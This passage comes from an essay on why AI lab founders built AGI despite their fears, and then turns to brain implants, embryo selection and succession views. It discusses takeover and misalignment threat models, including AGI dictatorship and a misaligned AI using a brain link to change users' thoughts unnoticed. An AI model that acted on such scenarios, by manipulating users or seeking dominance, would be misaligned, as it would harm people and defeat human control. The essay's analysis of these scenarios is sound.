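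In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Sutskever and Brockman thought that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might create such a dictatorship, and warned Musk that the company structure he wanted would let him create one too. Their fear suggests they believed AGI could be controlled, since a company can use AI to rule the world only if the AI does roughly what the company wants, and somebody convinced that no one could control AGI would have much less reason to care who owned it.

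The founders' theory of safety also assumed that AI would obey. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker, and Musk approved it. Brockman wrote that the most promising path was to use AI "to extend individual human wills", because many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. He expected the agents to serve their users, and added that he did not claim to have all the answers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also recommend a population of competing agents, though because they think perfect alignment is unattainable.

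### Hassabis's warning

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis wrote to Musk about the praise OpenAI's leaders were giving open-source AI, meaning AI whose code anyone can use. He told Musk that it was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. He linked to an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Earlier releases of the message blacked out Hassabis's name, but the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows it.

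Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised the essay's worry that if AI improves very suddenly at some point, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever accepted the point. He wrote, and Musk agreed ("Yup"), that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

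Sutskever addresses the danger of publishing but not the danger of adding a competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a third team often raises the chance of disaster even if it is as careful as the other two. Hassabis had his own reasons to discourage a new rival. The month before, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he raised everybody's pay in response. But Hassabis's warning could still be right even if it was self-interested, and the bidding for researchers was an early sign of the competition he warned about.

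The exchange also weakens openness as a reason for founding OpenAI. The founders had said they would spread AI's power by sharing it, but within weeks they privately agreed that they would have to share less research. They did not hide this completely, since Brockman wrote in a draft answer to Wired that giving research away might not remain the best approach. Sutskever still thought everybody should benefit from the finished AI. That is a promise about how the owners of a powerful AI will behave, and it requires much more trust in them than published code does.

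### Fear, ambition and money

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury rejected his claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the judge did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of whether the founders sincerely feared AI, and the testimony and exhibits are better evidence.

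Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. If Page said this, he held the succession view, and Musk had a better reason to beat Google than doubts about its competence. An AI that did exactly what Page wanted might still have been a catastrophe by Musk's standards. The emails confirm that Musk feared Google in 2015 and 2016, but the evidence for the conversation is his own testimony, given more than ten years later in a lawsuit where he wanted to appear as the guardian of a charity.

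Musk also explained his view of alignment in court by comparing AI to a "very smart child", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He said parents cannot control the child once it has grown up, but they can instil values such as honesty and integrity. So he doubts people can keep control of superintelligence but thinks they might still align it. The analogy is optimistic because, unlike AI systems, children are born with much of what they need to acquire human values.

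Rival motives are most visible in documents from 2017, when OpenAI's founders decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. In a July email that OpenAI released (2024), Sutskever wrote that there was reason to believe AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of a new for-profit company, and a draft ownership table gave him 51.2%. In a September email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns two or three years away drive their own decisions. That month Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", as Fortune (2026) quoted from the court record.

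Money explains OpenAI's founding in 2015 less well. OpenAI had no shares to sell, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk testified he gave it $38 million. By early 2016 the founding team was earning $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, although Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. These people were not poor, and some of them may have expected fame or later wealth, but they did give up money in the short term.

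Ambition is harder to rule out as a motive. Someone who wanted to make history would have wanted to build AGI first just as much as someone who feared what Google would do with it, and Altman's June plan opens with the aim of creating the first AGI. By 2017, founders who feared Google and founders who wanted money would also both have had reason to raise billions, because a laboratory needs that much to beat Google. Altman made that argument at the trial, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise what safe and powerful AI would cost, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). We can't tell from the emails which of these motives drove the founders. Their response to an offer from Google to slow down together might have shown this, because only the frightened founders would have wanted to accept.

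In July 2017 Musk named China as another rival. He forwarded an article about its plans to lead the world in AI, warned that it would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and suggested that this might be another reason to "change course". Brockman agreed completely. Google had not slowed down, and Musk added China without dropping any existing rival, so naming a new one does not suggest rationalisation.

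The four questions give a fairly clear result for OpenAI. Months before the launch, Altman and Musk recorded their fears, and Altman recorded his belief that AI development was inevitable. The argument for starting the company rested mainly on that belief, combined with doubt about safety. Ambition alone might explain Altman's decision, but Musk's donations make it harder to dismiss fear as a motive. People who took the same danger seriously acted differently. Those Altman thanked for reading drafts of his posts included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time; Holden Karnofsky, who worked in philanthropy; and Dario Amodei, who later joined OpenAI and left to start a competitor.

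In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, a pessimist about alignment, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because it came more than seven years after OpenAI's founding and reads partly as a taunt. It gets some support from Altman's 2015 posts, in which he thanks Muehlhauser and recommends *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which discusses many of the dangers that Yudkowsky warns about. Anyone who warns that AGI could decide humanity's future also tells ambitious people that it is possible and important, and they can accept that while rejecting the advice not to build it.

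### DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind fits the story about rivals least well. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, when few people were openly trying to build AGI and the founders had no obvious rival. Legg already had the danger in mind. He ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", and put the chance that it would cause human extinction within a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

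Shane Legg expected human-level AI by about 2028. But DeepMind's founders said their purpose was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which sounds much more like scientific ambition than reluctant duty. Curiosity and the hoped-for benefits would probably have been enough to motivate them. MIRI's researchers shared Legg's fear of advanced AI but kept to theory and warnings.

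Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. Their fullest early explanation, *Core Views on AI Safety*, dates from March 2023, two years after the company started, although Amodei had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety problems in 2016. *Core Views* sets out three possibilities: safety might turn out to be fairly easy, very hard but achievable, or essentially unsolvable. Anthropic did not claim to know which was true. If safety proved unsolvable, the company said, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world could prevent its development.

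So Anthropic's leaders wrote that believing alignment to be impossible would give them reason to stop. This agrees with the model, in which a founder with no chance of making AI safe never gains by building. But they might not conclude that alignment is impossible, because a company with investors, customers and thousands of employees has strong incentives to find the evidence inconclusive. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a joint slowdown is some sign that commercial interest does not decide everything the company does, though it committed Anthropic to little. Paul Christiano, who held the same belief and had led work on alignment at OpenAI, also left in 2021 and founded a nonprofit that studies alignment and does not build frontier models.

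Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline. That month he also signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In July he explained why he had started the company, saying that AGI now looked certain and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant" (quoted in Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing to create*). He said a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. His method for alignment was to make the AI "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

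Musk's belief in inevitability is explicit, and his fear of AI was on record long before he founded xAI. But the case for rationalisation is stronger at xAI than at OpenAI. In 2015 Musk thought the safest laboratory was a nonprofit that shared its work widely, and in 2023 he founded a for-profit company. He told the jury that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and, when asked by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, agreed that this risk applies to xAI.

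Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Savitt implied Musk worried more whenever somebody else was in charge. The article also notes that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted racist messages and made nonconsensual images of adults, which makes it harder to argue that xAI takes more care than its rivals. According to Fortune (2026), the judge told Musk's lawyers that their client was creating a company in the same field "despite these risks".

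Musk could reply that he has been consistent on the main point, that AI is coming and some influence over it is better than none. That belief may explain why he wanted to take part, but it would justify almost any project, so it does not explain the form his participation took. In late 2016 he already suspected that making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because it lacked urgency. According to a March statement by OpenAI (2024), when he left in 2018 he put its chance of success at zero and said he would build a competitor to Google inside Tesla. He has also defended Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a form of AI safety.

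Sutskever's case is almost the opposite, with great confidence about alignment and no mention of rivals. He founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In their announcement, they called building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Eleven months earlier, while Sutskever was co-leading OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, he and Jan Leike had written that they had no solution yet, but they clearly thought they could find one, since they gave themselves four years.

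The three founders said their company would have a single product and commercial pressure would not distract them from it. Investors still gave them $1 billion within three months, so belief and self-interest again favored the same choice. Leike, who had signed the same statement about the unsolved problem as one of the founders, also left OpenAI in 2024 because he was unhappy with how it treated safety. He joined Anthropic, an existing laboratory, instead of starting his own.

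### Whether any founder thought alignment impossible

The founders of AI companies are not examples of the belief that alignment is impossible, but it is only partly accurate to describe them as optimists about alignment who think powerful AI is inevitable. Altman and Musk stated outright that it is inevitable. Anthropic presents its strategy as a bet that applies if powerful AI is coming regardless. DeepMind's founders expected AGI without citing a race, and Safe Superintelligence claimed in its announcement only that superintelligence is within reach.

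Optimism is even less consistent among the founders. Sutskever and his co-founders were very optimistic, but Altman wrote that survival might be impossible, Legg put the danger as high as 50%, and Anthropic left the question open. The founders share a weaker belief, that safety is achievable and more likely if they build the AI themselves. In the model, this belief was enough to make building worthwhile even for a pessimistic founder who was more than about 91% certain that a rival would go ahead. Altman expressed roughly that degree of confidence when he wrote "almost definitely not."

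The claim that OpenAI would be safer than DeepMind deserves more scrutiny than OpenAI's founders gave it. DeepMind's Hassabis had been thinking about AI risk for years, and he warned OpenAI about safety in January 2016. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind mainly because of who would hold the power. Altman said at the trial that they had not thought any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). That is a respectable reason to want a second laboratory, but it is no reason to expect that laboratory to be better at alignment.

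Founding documents are limited evidence about whether people who believe alignment is impossible start AI companies. Founders have to attract staff and money, and few would tell recruits or investors that the project is hopeless. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Private emails are better evidence than press releases, but these were sent to collaborators whom the writer wanted to keep. People who privately gave up on alignment and therefore stayed out of the industry left no founding documents to examine. The apparent absence of believers among founders is consistent with the belief discouraging building, but some founders may have held it without saying so.

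### Who gains from saying that AI cannot be stopped

Critics object that the belief in inevitability is suspiciously useful to the people who express it. In his December 2025 Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability". He argues that companies that warn of an unstoppable and dangerous technology make themselves look indispensable, justify enormous investment and discourage regulation. Each can defend its speed by pointing to a competitor that might be less careful. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". O'Sullivan regards Anthropic's emphasis on safety as theatre too, and thinks all these companies are really motivated by profit.

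Müller and Spielkamp make a related criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems. They object that people start by assuming that AGI may be possible and end up treating its arrival as given. Every policy then has to work around AGI's arrival, when it ought to be one outcome that policy could promote or avoid. They add that worrying about superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term, because profits are safe if the AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

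The founders argue that abstaining would leave the field to less careful rivals. Altman made this argument to Musk in 2015, Musk made it himself in 2023, and Anthropic's bet rests on the same reasoning. The argument is sound if a rival will go ahead and is less careful. It becomes less convincing as more companies make it, because they cannot all be the most careful. They could all be more careful than some reckless outsider, but OpenAI's founders were worried about DeepMind, and xAI's founder was worried about OpenAI. Several of these laboratories exist because their founders distrusted an earlier one that had also promised safety.

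O'Sullivan's account of motive only partly fits the emails. When Altman wrote in a private message that AI could not be stopped, he had no AI company, no investors to impress and no regulator to deter. He did want Musk's support, so the message was a kind of pitch, but he does not seem to have invented the belief later to excuse a profitable business. O'Sullivan's account seems more accurate for 2017 and afterwards, when the same belief justified seeking billions of dollars and giving up much of the nonprofit structure. A belief that starts out sincere can last because it is profitable. Müller and Spielkamp's point about cost is too strong, because the safeguards Altman proposed in 2015 and the slowdown Amodei requested in 2026 would both be expensive for AI companies if governments imposed them.

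The most serious part of the criticism is O'Sullivan's argument that predictions of AGI come true because they attract money and researchers and persuade governments not to interfere. Sincere founders can have that effect as easily as cynical ones. OpenAI began as an attempt to keep Google from building AGI first, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the present boom. Google might have built something similar anyway, perhaps a little later. But Musk had helped found OpenAI because he was afraid of AGI, and when he said in 2023 that AGI looked certain to happen, the company's progress was probably a good part of his evidence.

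## Brain implants and human enhancement as an answer to AI

In 2016, the year after he helped found OpenAI, Musk started Neuralink as another response to advanced AI. Neuralink builds brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain cell activity so that software can turn it into computer commands. Some BCIs can also send signals back into the brain. Doctors hope to use them to help people who cannot move or speak. Musk wants healthy people to have them as well, because he thinks a fast enough connection would make AI part of us rather than a rival.

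### Musk's argument about bandwidth

Musk explained his reasoning in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a very long blog post from 2017. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody is going to stop it.
2. An AI that is separate from people might turn on them. Even if it didn't, they would end up "effectively useless or like a pet".
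3. People and AI stay separate mainly because communication between them is slow. Someone who uses a phone can only answer it by "moving two thumbs very slowly".
4. A BCI could make communication faster by orders of magnitude.
5. With a fast enough link, the AI would feel like a third layer of the user's own mind, on top of the limbic system, which produces emotions and urges, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning.
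6. If billions of people had this extra layer, AI would carry out the wishes of a great many people, and no single person or machine could dominate the rest.

The argument begins with the belief that AI is inevitable. Musk told the same blog in 2015 that "we shouldn't build it", but two years later he said his warnings had clearly had no impact, so he would have to help develop AI well. He did not say that alignment was impossible. Dezeen reported that he told a summit in Dubai in February 2017 that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

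The usefulness problem is that people might have nothing left to contribute, even if alignment is solved. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes Musk as later saying, "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind." So someone who fully expects alignment to work could still want Neuralink to succeed.

The final step, in which everyone has their own AI, resembles the theory of safety that OpenAI's founders held in 2016. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said he wanted a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it.

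### Altman's argument about two species

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman worries more about conflict than about speed. He thinks the development of AI "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. He reasons that if two species both want dominance and only one can have it, they will come into conflict. He therefore argues that people and AI should become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.

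Altman implicitly assumes that alignment will fail. An AI competes with people for dominance only if its goals conflict with theirs, and an AI that reliably did what its users intended would have no such goals. He then describes a team whose members all care about one another. This is close to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, but he doesn't explain how merging would bring it about.

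His idea of merging is also so broad that a reader could accept the whole essay and see no need for implants. He thinks merging has already begun, with phones and social media feeds that steer people's behaviour, and he counts becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one form of it.

Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a policy essay that quotes Altman, also presents merging with AI as a response to its inevitability. The author argues that hard limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, suspects that humanity will "roll the dice" for now, and concludes that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up, but has no idea whether it would be enough.

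### What Neuralink and Merge Labs are building

Business Insider's *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em* takes its title from a tweet in which Musk gave Neuralink's mission statement. The company's present device is much more modest. A surgeon removes a small circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that directs movement. When the patient intends to move, software translates the signals into commands for a computer. The first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years when he received his implant in January 2024. It lets him move a cursor with his mind, as Vance reports in *The Merge*, a magazine profile that shares its title with Altman's essay.

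In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The trial will enrol people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies so far. The implant is still experimental, and the company has not said how many people the new trial will include or how long it will last.

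By mid-2025 Neuralink had raised around $1.2 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *Neuralink raises $650m to widen use of brain implants*, and the latest round valued it at $9 billion. The company said the money would help it reach more patients and develop devices that "deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence". So Neuralink still tells investors about merging with AI, but as an opportunity, without mentioning the threat from AI.

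Altman's company, Merge Labs, is named after the idea in his essay. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised about $252 million in its seed round, a start-up's first major funding. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and the technology billionaire Gabe Newell among the investors. OpenAI was the largest investor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, which also describes the company's research as early-stage. Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, hoping to reach more neurons with less surgery.

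OpenAI's stated reasons for investing are very different from Altman's in 2017. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent", and that BCIs will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. It didn't mention a rival species or people losing their place to AI.

OpenAI's leaders may no longer believe the survival argument, or they may still believe it but think it is a poor advertisement for a company that sells AI. Altman co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity while running OpenAI, which could help explain why OpenAI backed it rather than another brain-computer interface company.

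### Whether the survival argument changed what they built

Musk was on record as fearing AI before he founded Neuralink, so he did not invent the fear later to promote the company. But the fear could be sincere and still have had little effect on what Neuralink makes. One way to check is to look at people who build brain implants but don't share that fear.

Researchers at the University of California, Davis gave a man with ALS an implant that turns his brain activity into speech. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the man used it independently every day for two years with 99% accuracy and works full time. Because implants have medical uses like this one, Neuralink's current patients and trials could look much as they do now even if Musk had never worried about AI.

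That similarity doesn't show that the fear is irrelevant, because even a company that wants to put implants in healthy people has to begin with seriously ill ones. Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, explained in Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* that the FDA approves an implant only if its benefits far outweigh its risks. In 2019, Musk gave Neuralink the aims of both curing serious illnesses and, in the long run, keeping human civilisation from being overtaken by AI.

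If the survival argument influences the companies, they should be in more of a hurry than other BCI developers, and they should aim for healthy users and more bandwidth than patients need. Neuralink shows some sign of hurry. Among the many people in the field interviewed for the Wait But Why post, few besides Musk seemed motivated by urgency.

Merge Labs fits the other two expectations. In its launch announcement, the company promised high-bandwidth devices that would be safe and accessible for broad use (Chowdhry, 2026, *Merge Labs*). But a company that only wanted to sell a popular gadget would promise the same. The survival argument may explain why Musk and Altman entered the field, but it explains much less about what their companies do.

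The argument may also have brought other people into the field. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) announces a move to Conduit, a start-up that trains AI to turn brain signals into text without surgery. Musk's 2017 interview inspired one of Conduit's co-founders to go into neurotechnology. The warning about AI may not have been the reason, though, because much of the interview post is about how delightful BCIs could be. Bashkansky quotes Musk and Altman on merging, but gives the reasons for joining as "the audacious vision, the brilliant people, and the fun problems".

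### Whether a faster link would make AI safer

A brain implant can carry information between a person and an AI, but it doesn't determine the AI's goals. Two governments can install a better telephone line and still go to war. If an AI's goals conflict with its user's, a faster link at best helps the user discover the conflict sooner.

Musk answers with his comparison to the brain. People use reasoning largely to get the food, comfort and company that older parts of the brain make them want, so a more intelligent system can serve a simpler one. But those parts evolved together in one body, and nobody knows how evolution made the arrangement work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wondered whether this was an example of successful alignment. Sutskever replied that how evolution encodes high-level desires is "really mysterious" and that he knew of no good hypothesis.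 The brain shows that the result Musk wants is possible, but not that a fast connection would produce it.

A fast link might even help a misaligned AI. The Wait But Why post warns that a hacker could use a BCI to change someone's thoughts or vote without the person noticing. A misaligned AI could do the same. Musk wants the AI's suggestions to feel like the user's own ideas, which would make them harder to distrust.

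When the blog's author pointed out that computers would still think much faster than people, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem. He called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in a different direction.

He could better argue that an interface that helped people understand an AI's plans would make the ratings they give it in training more reliable. But this works only if the AI explains its plans honestly, so merging with an AI would be most useful if it were already fairly well aligned.

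Sutskever puts merging at about that stage. On the podcast, he first said that the earliest very powerful AIs must care about sentient life, and that if they do, things could go well for quite some time. He then considered how people could keep their position in the long run. Everyone might have an AI that earned money for them, argued for their interests in politics and sent them a short report to approve. People would then no longer be taking part in anything, which Sutskever called a precarious position. He said, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution," and proposed that people become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++" so that they would understand whatever the AI understood.

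Sutskever offers merging as a remedy for the usefulness problem once alignment has succeeded, not as a substitute for alignment. The argument for merging seems much stronger as such a remedy, but it gives little help to people who think alignment is impossible. Yampolskiy, who is one of them, also rejects merging.

### Whether the link is the slow part

Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tested a related idea by estimating how fast people process information when they type, move, perceive and remember. They measured this in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the context, so a fast typist typing ten characters per second conveys about ten bits per second. Zheng and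 Meister found roughly similar rates in very different tasks, even though the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) uses this result to question Musk's argument. More electrodes can record more brain activity, and software can identify more of what that activity represents. But a person still has to choose what to say and confirm that the software got it right, and more electrodes do not necessarily speed up either step. A word that becomes active in the brain may be only one of several the person is considering. Jiang expects real gains for patients, whose normal channels of communication are damaged, but strongly diminishing returns beyond that.

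If the limit is in the brain, a perfect BCI would help healthy people only slightly. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to a study of 17 languages cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Musk was hoping for an improvement of orders of magnitude, but a BCI that matched the rate of speech would make someone who types at 10 bits per second only about four times faster, and they could get the same improvement by speaking.

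Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure of 10 bits per second. They argue that it seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. Jiang also allows that people may have a faster internal stream of plans and meanings that nobody has measured. Such a stream would help Musk's case a great deal if it exists. The objection about movement helps it only a little, because skills like keeping one's balance are not what he wants people to contribute to an AI.

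Bashkansky imagines a way around the limit in a scene set in 2027. The user wears a headband, and every ten seconds Conduit's model predicts from their vague thoughts what they would want to say and sends it to an AI agent. The signal can be noisy because the model fills the gaps from context, much as a navigation app uses a map to correct an inaccurate position. This could be very convenient, and it removes the delay of confirming each message. But the more the model fills in, the less of the message comes from the user, whereas Musk wanted to give people more influence over what AI does.

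### Whether implants will arrive in time

Musk told the Wait But Why blog in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use brain implants in about eight to ten years (between 2025 and 2027), subject to regulatory approval. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy* called his timeline "patently unrealistic" at the time. It pointed to NeuroPace, which started work on an epilepsy implant in 1997 and won approval in 2013, even though epilepsy is a serious condition for which brain surgery is already common. So far the sceptics have been closer to the truth, since at the end of 2026 Neuralink is only beginning its first pivotal trial in patients.

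Musk said in the same interviews that people should not develop superintelligence too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to want AI slowed down. Musk did sign the letter asking for a pause in March 2023, but he started xAI in the same month, and Altman has led OpenAI for most of the years since he wrote his essay. Both have helped shorten the time people have to merge with AI. They can reply that rivals would have built the AI anyway, but that reply depends on the inevitability belief, and it would not make implants ready any sooner.

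Some companies hope to save time by avoiding surgery. Merge Labs is trying ultrasound and Conduit uses a headband. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who has long predicted that people will merge with machines, joined Subsense, a start-up that wants users to inhale nanoparticles, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

OpenAI also expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research. That is plausible, but the same progress in AI brings superintelligence closer, so people gain time only if AI speeds up neuroscience more than it speeds up AI research.

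### Making people smarter first

Some pessimists want to make people smarter before anybody builds superintelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, worked at MIRI for seven years on how to keep AI from destroying humanity. According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he doesn't think anybody else currently is. A newspaper article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society reports his conclusion that solving it "wasn't possible—at least anytime soon". He therefore holds the weaker form of the impossibility belief, that alignment is out of reach for now, and he thinks the obstacle is a lack of human intelligence.

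In 2024 Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that argues for letting parents choose or edit their children's genes. He hopes some of the resulting children will be able to solve alignment. He also wants to stop the development of artificial general intelligence and give it the same stigma as experiments that make viruses more dangerous, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025).

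His plan needs a ban, or at least a long delay. A commenter under the forum post *New cause area* objects that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years, which is too late if AGI arrives within 15. The post argues that speeding up enhancement by ten years would still noticeably reduce the risk if AGI is 40 or 50 years away. The commenter finds this only partly convincing, because nobody knows that there is that much time. Benson-Tilsen is fairly hopeful that there is, and estimates a roughly 20% chance that AGI will come to treat humans as an obstacle by 2050.

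Musk considered genetics for Neuralink's purpose and rejected it. "Genetics is just too slow," he told Wait But Why, because a child takes twenty years to grow up. He and Benson-Tilsen both doubt that today's humans can keep superintelligence under control, and want to improve people. They chose different methods mainly because they disagree about whether AI can be stopped. If nobody can stop it, only a quick method is worth trying, but people who think a ban is possible can wait a generation.

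One clear advantage of smarter people over a merged AI is that they would be human, probably with ordinary human feelings, so nobody would have to give good values to a new kind of mind. But intelligence does not guarantee caution, and some of these people might use it to build superintelligence sooner, which is another reason the plan needs a ban.

Current methods would not produce such people. Companies can examine the embryos from fertility treatment and estimate each one's genetic tendency towards a higher IQ. Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation that choosing the best of five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Brian Armstrong, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, imagines clinics that make thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin cells. Choosing from 1,000 embryos would still add only about 7 points if the predicted scores follow a bell curve, because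 the best of 1,000 is about 2.8 times as far above average as the best of five.

Larger gains would probably require editing many genes at once, but scientists understand few of the genes involved. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union also prohibit editing embryos for reproduction.

The investors in this field do not share Benson-Tilsen's wish to stop AI. Altman, his husband and Armstrong were among the investors who put $30 million into Preventive, an embryo-editing start-up that says it aims to prevent disease. Mother Jones lists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among the backers of genetic optimisation, and notes that they and Altman have invested heavily in AI.

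Bootstrap Bio, whose founders openly argued that smarter people were needed to protect the world from AI, closed for lack of money. One failed start-up is weak evidence that this argument doesn't attract funding, but it is consistent with how Neuralink and Merge Labs raise money, which is by talking about patients and products.

Whole brain emulation, a more distant alternative, would involve scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy might think much faster than the original, and it would start with that person's values, which appeals to people who doubt that anyone can give an AI good values from scratch. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Most scientists who map brains want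 to understand them and treat disease, not compete with AI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warned that long before anyone can copy a whole brain, engineers may learn enough about how brains work to build a new AI on similar principles, without any particular person's values. People who hope for emulation therefore have the same reason as Benson-Tilsen to want a ban in the meantime.

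## The case for speeding up and for letting AI replace humanity

Brain implants and smarter children are meant to help people keep their place in a world with superintelligence. Some technologists hold the succession view and would give up that place to a worthy AI successor. Some accelerationists agree, while others just want AI sooner. Either position could come from despair, since someone who thinks nobody can control AI might decide to welcome it anyway. But most people who wrote the best-known texts in favour of succession or speed expected AI to turn out well, or disliked the idea of controlling it.

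### Moravec and his mind children

Hans Moravec, a longtime Carnegie Mellon roboticist, estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a human brain performs about ten trillion operations per second, a figure he scaled up from the nerve cells of the retina. He then plotted how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century and concluded that machines would overtake the brain in about 40 years. After that, they would design their own successors, take over the economy and inherit the Earth and the stars, while humans faded away like elderly parents. This summary comes from 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an interview Moravec gave that year.

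Moravec did not reach this view by giving up on control. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes a very hopeful plan for alignment, in which he expected people on Earth to keep robots obedient for a long time. Automated companies would do nearly all the work, and human voters would tax them to pay everybody a pension. Engineers would build the law into each company's software and make compliance one of its goals. Moravec thought this would produce "extraordinarily trustworthy entities, happy to die to ensure their legality". If one company went rogue anyway, the others would act together to suppress it.

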